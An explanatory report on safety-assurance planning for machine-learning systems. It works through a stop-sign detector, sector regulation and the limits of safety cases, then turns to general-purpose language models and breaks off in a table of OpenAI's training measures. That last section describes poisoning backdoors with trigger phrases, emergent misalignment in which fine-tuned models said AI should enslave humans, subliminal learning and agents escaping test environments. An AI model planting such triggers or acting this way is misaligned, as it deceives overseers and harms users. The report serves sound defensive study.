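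A guard for the stop-sign car is harder to build because it also has to detect what is on the road. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency braking, the obvious candidate, did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections, the kind to expect when a car runs a stop sign.

A second detector helps less if both detectors find the same signs difficult. If two detectors each miss one sign in 10,000 and fail independently, both will miss only one in 100 million. Now suppose leaves hide one sign in 1,000, and each detector misses a tenth of these signs and no others. Each still misses one sign in 10,000. But even if their errors on the hidden signs are unrelated, both will miss one sign in 100,000, a thousand times as many as if they failed independently across all signs.

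A map of known stop signs would fail for different reasons than the detector. It may lack a sign that workers put up last week, but leaves covering a sign don't affect it. If the map lacks 1% of signs and the detector misses one sign in 2,000, whether or not the sign is mapped, the car overlooks one sign in 200,000. The team would have to test whether the detector is equally reliable on mapped and unmapped signs, since roadworks may bring new signs and unusual views of them at the same time.

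Layers can also share a weak point. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the car kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other categories, and never correctly predicted her path. The car had cameras, radar and laser sensors, but all of them relied on a poor program to combine their results.

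### The case for assuring the model itself

The opposing view, which Bloomfield and Rushby call the "trustworthiness" perspective, is that careful training, testing and analysis can justify some confidence in the learned model itself. Its supporters can reasonably reply to the argument for guards that if a guard needs a camera and a learned detector to see the road, somebody has to assure that detector too. A guard without one is easier to assure but cruder, and a car that brakes hard whenever a simple rule requires it may cause rear-end collisions. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such systems need both approaches, though they think the evidence for learned perception is still inadequate by itself.

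AMLAS belongs mainly to this second approach, but Paterson and colleagues aim only to show that a component meets the requirements allocated to it. They treat safety as a property of the whole system and expect designers to provide redundancy and ways to recover from failure. The remaining disagreement with critics is over how much weight a safety case may give to evidence about the model.

Under the sample-size formula, the team can claim a miss rate of one in 2,000 after 5,990 failure-free approaches to randomly chosen signs. Bloomfield and Rushby would call that weak assurance, which they place at around one failure in a thousand. Good records of the data and training make the result more believable, because they rule out leakage and other causes of false success, but they do not justify a claim of one in a million. To claim a miss rate lower than the tested one, the team has to rely on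 layers with different causes of failure.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

One such layer watches for pictures unlike those the model learned from. Engineers call this out-of-distribution detection. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish three places where a sign detector can go wrong:

| Where the picture lies | Example | Can a check for unfamiliar pictures help? |
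|---|---|---|
| Outside the operating domain | A Chinese sign in front of a car built for Europe | Often |
| Inside the domain, but scarcely in the data | A rare sign with only a few training pictures | Sometimes |
| In the data, but not learned | A sign that the model failed to learn because of its training settings | Hardly, because the picture looks familiar |

Hodge and colleagues also list causes unrelated to the scenery, such as a camera that has started to blur or a program that reads a Fahrenheit temperature as Celsius. A monitor can catch such faults early, and its records show whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold.

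False alarms limit the monitor's use. If one frame in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the monitor flags 95% of these frames and 1% of ordinary ones, fewer than one alarm in ten would be real. At 30 frames a second, the car would get about 18 false alarms a minute. As with false stop signs, requiring several alarms in a row helps only with false alarms caused by brief disturbances.

Another approach is to measure the conditions directly. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance combine readings such as visibility, light and speed with the model's uncertainty to estimate how reliable a parking system's detector is at that moment. They also use a program to learn the limits of safe operation from simulations. One of their example rules separates low speeds from high, and another separates thick fog from thin. Depending on what "yes" means in these rules, they imply either that the car is safer in thick fog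 than in thin fog or that it is more dangerous at low speeds. Both implications are implausible, so an engineer should review such rules before they are used in a car.

### From the laboratory to the car

The detector that passed verification may differ from the one in the car. In stage 6 of AMLAS, engineers list their assumptions about the hardware, sensors, software libraries and expected inputs, and check each one against the finished system. In the stop-sign example, the car's small computer needs a lighter software library than the developers used. This library stores the model's weights with fewer digits, which may make the detector less accurate, so the team repeats the verification tests on the car's own hardware. When the team sets a limit on how many times the verification data can be used, it should reserve some uses for these repeat tests.

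### The release decision

No detector passes in every condition, so the people who decide on its release need a list of its known weaknesses. ISO/PAS 8800 requires the team to report to the designers of the vehicle any safety requirement that the AI system does not fully meet, and any that it meets only in some conditions. Hawkins makes this list one of the outputs of the work. For the stop-sign car, part of it might look like this, with invented results:

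| Known weakness | Evidence | What the car does about it |
|---|---|---|
| Misses 8% of signs when visibility is below 200 metres | 24 misses in 300 approaches | Does not start a driverless trip in such fog; slows down and stops safely if it meets some |
| Finds half-hidden signs only within 40 metres | Hard verification set | Slows down before junctions where the map shows a stop sign |
| No real pictures of signs covered with snow | Empty cell in the coverage table | Stays out of service during snowfall and until workers have cleared the signs |

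After a failed verification, the team can improve the detector or its data, change the requirements or, as Hawkins suggests, ask the vehicle's designers to limit its use to a certain level of fog. A limit is often the quickest solution, but the sensor that measures the fog then needs its own requirements and tests. Changing a requirement is legitimate if the new one still controls the hazard. If the only reason for the change is that the detector failed, the person responsible for accepting the release should refuse it.

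### What reopens the plan

A release applies to one version of the detector in one setting. Paterson and colleagues apply the stage 6 checks to the first deployment and every later update. The plan should state in advance which changes require the team to return to an earlier stage, and which stage that is. Some regulators also have their own rules for changes to a model.

| Change | Where the work starts again |
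|---|---|
| A new hazard, or a wider operating domain such as another country or a higher speed | Hazard analysis |
| A new camera or a new mounting position | Data requirements |
| New data or corrected labels | Checks on the dataset, followed by retraining |
| Retraining, even on the same data | Checks on training, then verification with fresh pictures |
| A new chip or software library | Tests on the car's hardware |
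| A monitor or indicator passes its limit | Investigation, with restricted use until the team knows the cause |

Hazards can turn up after release. Paterson and colleagues mention a program that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. Its use revealed a hazard that nobody had identified during design. The program could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the tissue on its map. The team therefore returned to the hazard analysis in stage 1.

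To help find such problems before they cause accidents, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend safety performance indicators, which are limits on less serious events that warn of more serious ones. For example, a car should normally stay at least a metre from pedestrians, and frequent breaches suggest a fault before anyone is hurt. For the stop-sign detector, the team could record the distance at which the car first detects each sign. If the typical distance drops from 80 metres to 60 after an update, the team has a reason to investigate, even if the car hasn't missed any signs.

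The developers also have to start counting road miles again after retraining, because miles driven with the old detector provide little evidence of how often the new one fails. Suppose 100 cars each drive 1,000 miles a month and the developers release a retrained detector every month. Each version would cover 100,000 miles before being replaced, a third of the distance needed to check the limit of one missed sign in 2,000. The developers would have to retrain less often, or test each new version on several thousand new signs before release.

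## Who can stop the work, and what sector rules demand

The team behind the stop-sign detector will want to release it on schedule, but most of the checks in the plan take time, so the plan has to name who can delay the project and who can overrule them. Sector rules partly determine who has this authority, but they differ in how early anyone outside the company reviews the work.

### The hazard log and the gates

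A hazard log is a running record of the hazards and of every finding that affects them. Each entry names the hazard, its suspected cause, the person responsible for it, the evidence needed to close the entry, and its current status. The team should write down the required evidence when it opens the entry, because later it will be tempted to accept whatever work it has done as sufficient. Someone other than the person who made the repair should close the entry.

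A gate needs a criterion that two people would judge in the same way. "The data are sufficiently representative" leaves room for argument, and close to a deadline the project manager tends to win it. "At least 200 different stop signs photographed in rain of more than 4 millimetres an hour" is something people can count. For the stop-sign car, the gates might look like this:

| Gate | Example of a criterion | Who accepts the evidence | What the team can't do until then |
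|---|---|---|---|
| Main collection | Every hazard leads to at least one data requirement | Safety engineer | Book cars and labellers |
| Large training run | Every dangerous condition has its minimum number of signs, and the labels have passed their audit | Safety engineer | Use the large computers |
| Verification | The developers have frozen the detector and recorded its version | Head of the verification team | Submit the detector for testing |
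| Release | No severe hazard has an open entry without a signed deviation | Executive outside the project | Install the detector in cars |

Each of these gates controls something the project needs. If failing a gate leads only to a note in the minutes, the team will probably continue the work.

### Who may say no

An independent assessor examines the evidence and advises on whether it meets the criteria. Under ISO 26262, the required independence rises with the integrity level. At level D, which might apply to running a stop sign, the assessor must not depend on the developing department for management, resources or authority to release the product. The plan should also give the assessor enough paid time to read the evidence, access to the raw data, and direct contact with an executive outside the project.

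Advising on the work and stopping it are separate powers. A workable rule is that anyone on the team can ask for a pause, the safety engineer can order one, and only the outside executive can lift it, in writing. The safety engineer shouldn't need proof to order a pause. Suppose a three-day pause costs £60,000 and a recall after release would cost £5 million. Counting only money, the pause is worthwhile if it has more than a 1.2% chance of preventing a recall. A well-founded suspicion can meet that standard. OpenAI, however, released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease.

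Some requirements will remain unmet at release. For each one, the team needs a deviation record that states the requirement, the size of the shortfall, the restrictions that compensate for it, who accepted it, and when that acceptance ends. Without an end date, the deviation can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

### Too few pictures in heavy rain

Hawkins's team found too few images of heavy rain and added synthetic ones. Here is how a stricter project might handle the same finding, with invented figures:

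| Week | Finding | Decision | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | The set has 30 pictures of stop signs in heavy rain, all of the same sign. The plan requires 200 signs. | The data lead opens an entry under "car runs a stop sign". | Open |
| 7 | The program that discards blurred pictures had removed 45 other signs. | The data lead restores them, which leaves 154 to find. | Open |
| 8 | The project manager proposes to fill the gap with synthetic rain. | The safety engineer blocks the large training run but allows small experiments. | Open |
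| 10 | A small detector misses 16 of the 46 real signs without synthetic rain and 11 with it. | The assessor considers the difference too small to rely on. Collection starts. | Open |
| 19 | The set has 203 signs. | The safety engineer allows the large training run. | Open until verification |
| 28 | The detector misses 12 of 299 new signs in heavy rain, or 4%. The limit is 1%. | The executive accepts a deviation for six months, during which the car stays out of heavy rain. | Open, with a restriction |
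| 50 | A retrained detector passes 299 further signs without a miss. | The assessor closes the entry, and the restriction ends after tests on the car's hardware. | Closed |

Using the many pictures in light rain, as the project manager might also suggest, isn't enough. The National Academies illustrate why with two rows of stop-sign pictures, the first taken in difficult conditions and the second in harsher ones. They expect a system trained on the first row to have trouble with the second.

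If heavy rain falls during 2% of driving and a car passes 20 stop signs per 1,000 miles, collecting 154 examples of stop signs in heavy rain would take about 385,000 miles of ordinary driving. The team instead lists known stop signs and sends cars to them when heavy rain is forecast. It can do this in two months only because it noticed the gap while the cars and drivers were still available.

The executive needs a calculation before signing the deviation. With 2% of signs in heavy rain and 4% of those missed, rain alone would cause the car to miss one sign in 1,250, which already exceeds the overall limit of one in 2,000. If a rain sensor keeps the car off the road in 90% of heavy rain, the share of signs missed because of rain becomes

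$$0.02 \times 0.10 \times 0.04 = 0.00008$$

or one in 12,500. That uses up 16% of the permitted misses. But the sensor may fail mostly in the worst rain, where the detector might miss 20% of signs, and then rain would use up 80%. The National Academies warn that a system for recognising whether a car is inside its operating domain makes errors of its own if it relies on machine learning. The team therefore has to test the sensor and the detector in the same downpours.

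The team was right to keep the entry open in week 19, when the dataset reached its target of 200 signs, because the target was only an estimate of what the detector would need. The entry was about a car running a stop sign in the rain, and only the verification results could show whether that problem was fixed.

### What must exist at each point

The rules and guidance for different sectors call for similar work, but they assign the checking to different people:

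| Sector | Before data collection | Before training | Before release | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles | Safety requirements on the model; requirements and a design for the dataset | A verified and validated dataset | An assurance argument and an evaluation of it | An independent assessor; the vehicle approval authority |
| Medical devices, United States | A design plan under the maker's quality system | Records of the data; no separate approval | Evidence on the data and performance | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
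| Health software, England | A clinical risk management plan; hazards identified with clinicians | Clinicians' judgement of the data | A hazard log and a clinical safety case | The maker's clinical safety officer; the hospital |
| Aviation, European Union | A description of the operating domain; data requirements | Checked, separate datasets | Evidence of learning assurance and of the whole system's safety | The aviation authority |
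| Nuclear power, United Kingdom | A hazard analysis of the whole system | A justification of the data | A safety case | The operator's independent reviewers; the nuclear regulator |
| Defence, United Kingdom | The intended use, its risks and the people responsible | Records of the data and their quality | Safety evidence and approval at a level that fits the risk | Senior officers; defence safety regulators |

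In most of these sectors, outsiders have their strongest powers at release. By then, adding a condition that is missing from the data is expensive, so the early gates depend on people inside the company.

Nuclear power comes closest to an exception. Under the standard conditions of a British nuclear site licence, the regulator can divide construction or a modification into stages and forbid the operator to start the next stage without its consent. It can also order the operator to shut down a process. An AI developer could copy the consent rule by requiring the outside executive's consent before it collects data.

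**Road vehicles.** ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 for series-production vehicles other than mopeds. It covers the dataset life cycle, managing AI safety, and building an assurance argument, including how to evaluate the argument and what role numerical targets should play. In Britain, under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car may not drive itself until the government authorises it.

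**Medical devices in the United States.** In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life. Under the draft, makers would describe in their applications how they collected and labelled their data, kept training and test data apart, and will monitor performance. The FDA put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is also among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal 2027.

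The FDA has already finalised its advice on updates in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). In such a plan, a maker describes the changes it intends to make to a device and how it will assess each one, so it sets the criteria for an update before seeing the results. For example, the maker of a program that finds cancer in scans could propose to retrain it once a year on scans from new hospitals. It would release the new version only if sensitivity stayed above 90% and specificity above 95% on fresh test data. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application.

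**Health software in England.** NHS England's standard DCB0129 requires the makers of health IT systems to manage clinical risk, appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer and keep a hazard log. A companion standard, DCB0160, covers the hospitals and other organisations that use the systems. *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, the supplement to AMLAS, also has clinicians help to describe the clinical setting, write the model's requirements, judge the data and test the finished system.

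The supplement warns makers against assuming that old records from the hospital that will use the system are free of bias. It also calls for makers to write a safety requirement on data drift (the gradual change of incoming data away from the training data) in stage 2 and satisfy it in stage 6. If a maker claims that it can install and monitor its model without the hospital's help, the hospital should ask for clear evidence. Teams should check the supplement's cross-references, because it follows the 2021 edition of AMLAS. For instance, it places changes to the model under goal G6.8, which doesn't exist in Paterson and colleagues' 2025 deployment argument.

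**Aviation.** The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term "learning assurance" for planned work to find and correct errors in the data and training. Aircraft engineers traditionally draw development as a V, with requirements and design on the way down and tests on the way up. A 2024 EASA concept paper adds a second V for the data and the learned model, making a W. Developers check the model after training and, as in stage 6 of AMLAS, again after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer.

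**Nuclear power.** Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the Office for Nuclear Regulation, recommends analysing the whole system, including its operators, before the AI component. Operators may have to recognise when the AI is going wrong and step in. Adelard considers it infeasible in most cases to assure a system that keeps learning during operation, since this would require showing that every possible change in its behaviour is safe. The FDA's approach avoids this problem as long as the maker tests each new version before using it. Adelard also notes that AI may be easier to justify in design and maintenance, where people have more opportunity to check its output than while a plant is running.

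**Defence.** The UK Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), applies to AI from planning to disposal. Defence organisations must name a senior officer responsible for AI, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. These rules make clear who can refuse approval, but a senior officer far from the project depends on the log being kept honestly.

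### Which texts bind

| Text | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it |
| FDA guidance on AI devices and change control plans | Advisory; the law on approving devices binds |
| DCB0129 | Binding on makers of health IT systems for the NHS and social care in England |
| NHS supplement to AMLAS | Advisory |
| EASA's concept paper on machine learning | Advisory; aviation law binds |
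| Adelard's report | A consultant's advice to the regulator; the site licence binds |
| JSP 936 | Binding within the Ministry of Defence, and on suppliers through their contracts |
| Articles 9 and 10 of the EU AI Act | Binding law, but makers don't have to comply until December 2027 or August 2028 |

The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA as saying that its guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". A maker who ignores them still has to convince the agency another way. British law has a similar effect. According to the Institution of Engineering and Technology's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), British authorities expect makers to demonstrate that a system is safe, which makers normally do by following recognised standards. If none fits, they have to argue from first principles, and the institution recommends caution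 where the consequences could be severe. It adds that following its own guidance may not be enough to comply with the law.

### Articles 9 and 10 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act turns several parts of a safety assurance plan into legal duties for the makers of high-risk systems. *Article 9* requires them to manage risks throughout the system's life and to judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. They must also test the system before release against measures and probability thresholds set in advance, so a team cannot choose its permitted miss rate after seeing the results.

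The European Commission's *Article 10* requires makers to assess which datasets they need, state their assumptions about what the data represent, and identify gaps that prevent compliance and ways to close them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. If the rain example had involved a product covered by this article, the maker would have been legally required to address the gap.

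Neither article sets a date for the first risk analysis or data requirements. A maker could collect the data, write the assessment afterwards and still define its thresholds before the final test. Makers must plan and run risk management over the system's whole life, which suggests that they should start earlier, but this wording is much less precise than requiring a check before data collection.

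The European Union postponed these duties in an amendment in force since 27 July 2026. They apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's own list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products under EU safety laws, such as medical devices. A system already on the market before the date that applies to it has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If such an older system is intended for public authorities, its makers and users have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. Makers who retrain an older medical program will therefore need to know whether the retraining counts as a significant change.

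Late standards were one reason for the postponement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide last updated in October 2026, explains that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. A maker that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding duties. For the data and the risk analysis, makers must decide for themselves for now what "sufficiently representative" means.

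Articles 9 and 10 would not apply directly to the stop-sign detector even if the car drove in Germany. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act, lists the few articles that apply to AI in cars, aircraft and certain other products with their own safety laws, and Articles 9 and 10 aren't among them. The European Union expects those laws to include corresponding requirements eventually, and officials writing new aviation rules for AI safety components must take the Act's requirements into account. The 2026 amendment moved machinery into the same group and obliges the Commission to add AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. The Act does not cover AI that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes.

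Even a high-risk product covered by the Act may not need an outside inspection. If the product's own safety law lets the maker assess it by following harmonised standards, the maker can still do so under the amendment. The company's own assessor may then be the only independent person who reads the evidence.

### What the trials of AMLAS found

Teams have tried AMLAS in healthcare, vehicles and aerospace. Paterson and colleagues summarise three applications.

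Festor and colleagues applied it to the AI Clinician, a reinforcement-learning program that recommends doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis. The first two stages were the hardest because clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on what an unsafe treatment was and how the program could contribute to one. They defined four hazardous situations and compared the program's recommendations with doctors' past decisions. The program made fewer hazardous choices in three of the four, with no clear difference in the last. The hazard analysis led the team to change the reward to discourage unsafe doses and train a safer version before any patient received a recommended dose. However, past records can't show whether patients would have done better under the program's recommendations.

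Borg and colleagues, who don't belong to the York group, wrote a full safety case for a system that brakes for pedestrians. They found the context and the safety requirements especially important and went through the stages repeatedly. Their system ran only in a simulator, so the trial is evidence that a team can carry out the method from start to finish, but it does not show that a car using the system would be safe on a road.

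In the aerospace trial, Hawkins and others built the argument for a satellite wildfire-detection system around two hazards, a missed fire and a false alarm, and traced both through all six stages. The trial is the clearest evidence that the method can trace a hazard down to the data and training, but several of the researchers had also designed AMLAS.

None of the three studies compares projects with and without an early plan. Paterson and colleagues report "some evidence of applicability", and their further case studies will provide qualitative insights. They do not settle how to set precise measures for the safety requirements or how to justify the data requirements on safety grounds, so a team that follows AMLAS closely will still have to work out both itself.

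Researchers could test whether planning early helps by using student teams and a simulated car. They would leave one dangerous condition out of the data given to every team, have half the teams write a plan first, and measure what share of each group noticed the gap before release. If planning raised that share from 50% to 75%, a study with about 58 teams in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Until someone runs such a study, the case for planning early rests on individual examples and on reasoning about cost and lost evidence.

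### The case against safety cases

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the fleet for the Ministry of Defence. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the work had suffered from a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for some 30 years.

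BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. The fire hazard at the centre of the accident, a hot-air duct close to fuel, was both open and unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without properly checking it, and the ministry's project team accepted the result. The fatal hazard remained unresolved even though the project had a list of hazards, an independent adviser and people with the authority to refuse the work.

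Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, writes in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports the argument and discount evidence against it. The reviewer receives a document built from the favourable evidence, and will find it easier to check whether its parts fit together than to notice what its writers left out. If analysts start after the design is complete, they can do little about a bad finding except explain it away. Leveson also finds little evidence that requiring safety cases makes systems safer. She wants analysts to try to show that a system is unsafe, and to begin early enough to change the design.

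Her criticism applies especially to learned models, because developers can measure them in so many ways. The writer of a case for the stop-sign detector could report average precision instead of the number of signs missed altogether, or leave out pictures that the camera software had rejected, and each figure would still be correct. The standard diagrams don't help much either, because the basic symbols that Paterson and colleagues list for goal structuring notation include none for an objection. The notation's 2021 standard does add a way to draw challenges.

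Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, write them with the people who operate the aircraft, and call them "risk cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong. Writing a plan at the start addresses part of Leveson's criticism, because it fixes the claims and pass marks before anyone knows which results will be favourable. But people's wish to see the project succeed can still influence the plan, for example by leading them to leave snow out of the list of conditions.

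Bloomfield and Rushby propose recording counter-arguments, which they call defeaters, in the assurance case itself, each with the evidence that answers it or as a remaining doubt. If the team claims that the training data cover heavy rain, an assessor could object that the pictures show very few different signs, that most of the rain was only just heavy enough to count, or that labellers overlooked signs behind the spray. The team can check all three. But writers who want a quick approval can fill the list with objections they already know how to answer, so the assessor should write some too.

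Evidence is worth more if a bad system would probably have failed the test. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a dataset has a dangerous gap ($D$), and that a good dataset passes a check 95% of the time. After a pass, the chance of a gap is

$$P(D \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.2\,q}{0.2\,q + 0.8 \times 0.95}$$

where $q$ is the chance that a dataset with the gap also passes. If the check only counts pictures, $q$ might be 90%, and a pass lowers the chance of a gap from 20% to 19%. If a separate team tests the detector in conditions from its own list, $q$ might be 10%, and a pass lowers it to under 3%. Both results would look equally good in a safety case. The plan should therefore state for each piece of evidence what result would count against the claim, and how likely a faulty dataset or model would be to produce it.

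Some evidence can still fail after release. Paterson and colleagues cite work by Denney and Pai on uncrewed aircraft that use a neural network to taxi. Indicators track the network's performance, and the aircraft have recovery measures for when that performance drops. In such a "dynamic" safety case, new measurements can undermine a claim that was sound when the engineers signed it.

Independent challenge failed in the Nimrod project because the adviser didn't do the work, so a plan should also test the assessor. Before the review, somebody outside the project can plant ten flaws in a copy of the safety case, such as a test set that overlaps with the training data or a requirement with no evidence behind it. An assessor who finds none of them probably hasn't read the document. If the assessor finds eight, along with 12 real flaws, there are probably about 15 real flaws in total, provided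 the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones.

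## Plans for general-purpose models, where training itself needs a safety case

The developers of the stop-sign detector know where the car will drive, what a correct answer looks like and what may happen after a wrong one. A large language model learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and people then use it for almost anything. AMLAS is not mainly concerned with such models. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), which several designers of AMLAS worked on, applies AMLAS only to models built for a specific purpose. It uses a separate argument for general-purpose models, whose developers did not have a particular final system in mind.

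### Where the method stops working

| Part of the method | Stop-sign detector | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | British public roads | Whatever users and other programs send it |
| Correct answer | A box around the sign | Often several, or none that people agree on |
| Data requirements | Conditions and classes that a team can list | No list of what the text should contain |
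| Hazards | Known, for the most part, before collection | Some depend on abilities that developers discover after training |

*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains what goes wrong in the first row. Safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system and stating the conditions outside it. A boundary that is too narrow leaves some risks that nobody deals with, while one that is too wide makes the engineers responsible for things they can't control. For a car, the boundary is roughly the car itself. It is harder to draw for a language model that works as an agent, meaning that it acts through software tools. If the model writes a program, starts it on a rented computer and lets it send messages, it is hard to decide whether that program belongs to the system or to its surroundings. Long doubts that anyone yet knows how to apply the usual methods to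 very capable AI.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers train general-purpose models on uncurated data with a simple objective, and find out afterwards what the models can do. A hazard analysis done at the start of the project will therefore have gaps, however careful it is. The plan can still set out in advance what the developers will test during training and which results will stop the run. For example, they could test the model after every doubling of training compute and pause if it breaks into more than a fifth of the computers in a sealed practice network. Training would resume only after another team had tested the barriers around the model. An ability could develop quickly between two tests and go unnoticed until the second, so the plan also needs to justify the interval.

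Nobody can read all of the training data. A model with 13 billion parameters, small by current standards, might learn from 260 billion tokens, or about 195 billion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 1,800 hours a year would need about 7,200 years to finish them.

### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Anyone can publish text on the web and wait for developers to collect it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much text an attacker would need. The researchers came from several organisations, including Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Their experiment went like this:

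1. They made poisoned documents from a passage of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.
2. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 of these into the training data of models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The larger models also got more clean text.
3. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, and varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes. This gave 72 models.
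4. They tested whether each model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it.

One hundred poisoned documents did not work reliably, but 250 were enough at every model size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave them no protection. The 250 documents made up about 0.0035% of the tokens in the smallest models' training data and 0.00016% in the largest models'.

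A random audit is therefore unlikely to find the poisoned documents unless it is very large. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest dataset has 260 million of them, and about one in a million is poisoned. Auditors who read 10,000 documents would have a 1% chance of finding a poisoned one. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 3.1 million. Doubling the dataset would double that number without adding to the attacker's work.

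Automatic filters can do better. A filter that recognises 99% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would flag 248 poisoned documents and about 260,000 harmless ones. So many false alarms would make a monitor in a car useless, but developers filtering training data can discard everything flagged and lose only about 0.1% of the data. Two or three poisoned documents would remain, far fewer than the 100 that were too few for the attack to work reliably.

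The filter has to detect the poison, though. Random tokens are easy to spot, but an attacker who wants a model to write insecure programs after a trigger would plant programs that look normal. Souly and colleagues leave open whether the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant for larger models and more complicated behaviour. They saw a similar pattern when poisoned examples in fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples) taught models to obey harmful requests after a trigger.

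### Narrow data with wide effects

Inspectors can sometimes see a fault in the training data without being able to predict its effect on the model. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning it. The examples covered only programming, but the researchers then asked the model open questions on other subjects. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, such as recommending something dangerous or saying that AI should enslave humans. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the share was about 6%.

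| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers to the selected questions |
|---|---|
| None (the original GPT-4o) | 0% |
| Insecure code, without a warning | About 20% |
| Secure code | 0% |
| Insecure code that the user requests for a security class | Practically 0% |
| Insecure code after a trigger, secure code otherwise | About 50% with the trigger, under 0.1% without it |

A code scanner would have found the bad examples, but the team would probably then have expected the model to write insecure code, and would have tested its code. The row about the security class is a harder case for the usual data checks. The assistant's code has the same flaws in both sets, which differ only in what the user asked for, so an audit of the answers alone would give the harmful and harmless sets the same score.

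The last row is a problem for testing because testers who don't know the trigger would see, on average, fewer than one misaligned answer in 1,000 questions.

Another experiment produced a misaligned model from data with nothing visibly wrong in it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, had a misaligned model write sequences of numbers, removed numbers with sinister associations such as 666, and fine-tuned a copy of the model it was derived from on the rest. That copy gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of questions, compared with under 1% for copies trained on an ordinary model's numbers. The effect depends on the two models having the same, or nearly the same, starting weights. This condition is realistic because developers often use one model to produce training data for its successors.

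The number sequences could be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete, as AMLAS requires, and training on them could still make the model violate a safety requirement. The only written evidence of this dataset deficiency would be a record of which model produced the sequences.

### Detection inside the model

Several groups have therefore looked for signs of misalignment in the model's internal activity. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that was linked to toxic characters in fiction and similar text, and that grew stronger in misaligned models. In some mixtures of good and bad fine-tuning data, the pattern was already stronger when 5% of the data were wrong, although behavioural tests still showed no misalignment. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely repaired the model.

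In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) apply a related idea before training. They find the direction of internal activity that corresponds to a trait, such as flattery, and measure how far each training example would push the model in that direction. The method picked out examples that a language model had missed when asked to judge the text.

Both methods need someone to name the trait first, so they share the weakness of the list of weather conditions for the stop-sign detector. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer scanner that doesn't need this. Poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then tries them as triggers and checks for unusual attention patterns and outputs. It requires the model's weights and works better on triggers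 that always cause the same output than on ones that cause, for example, subtly flawed code.

This gives the plan another check that takes few resources, though it doesn't replace a data audit. Developers can measure the known patterns before and after each round of fine-tuning, and open an entry in the hazard log if one of them rises, even when the model passes its behaviour tests.

### OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning

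In reinforcement learning, developers can inspect only the tasks and the graders in advance. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for this stage, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The guidelines followed several incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments or did things their operators had not intended (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026; AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

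The guidelines concern the most advanced training runs. Before starting or continuing one, the training team would have to argue in writing that the run is safe. The journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the measures in detail:

| Measure | Fault it is meant to catch |
|---|---|
| Programs and people review the datasets | Data that teach bad behaviour |
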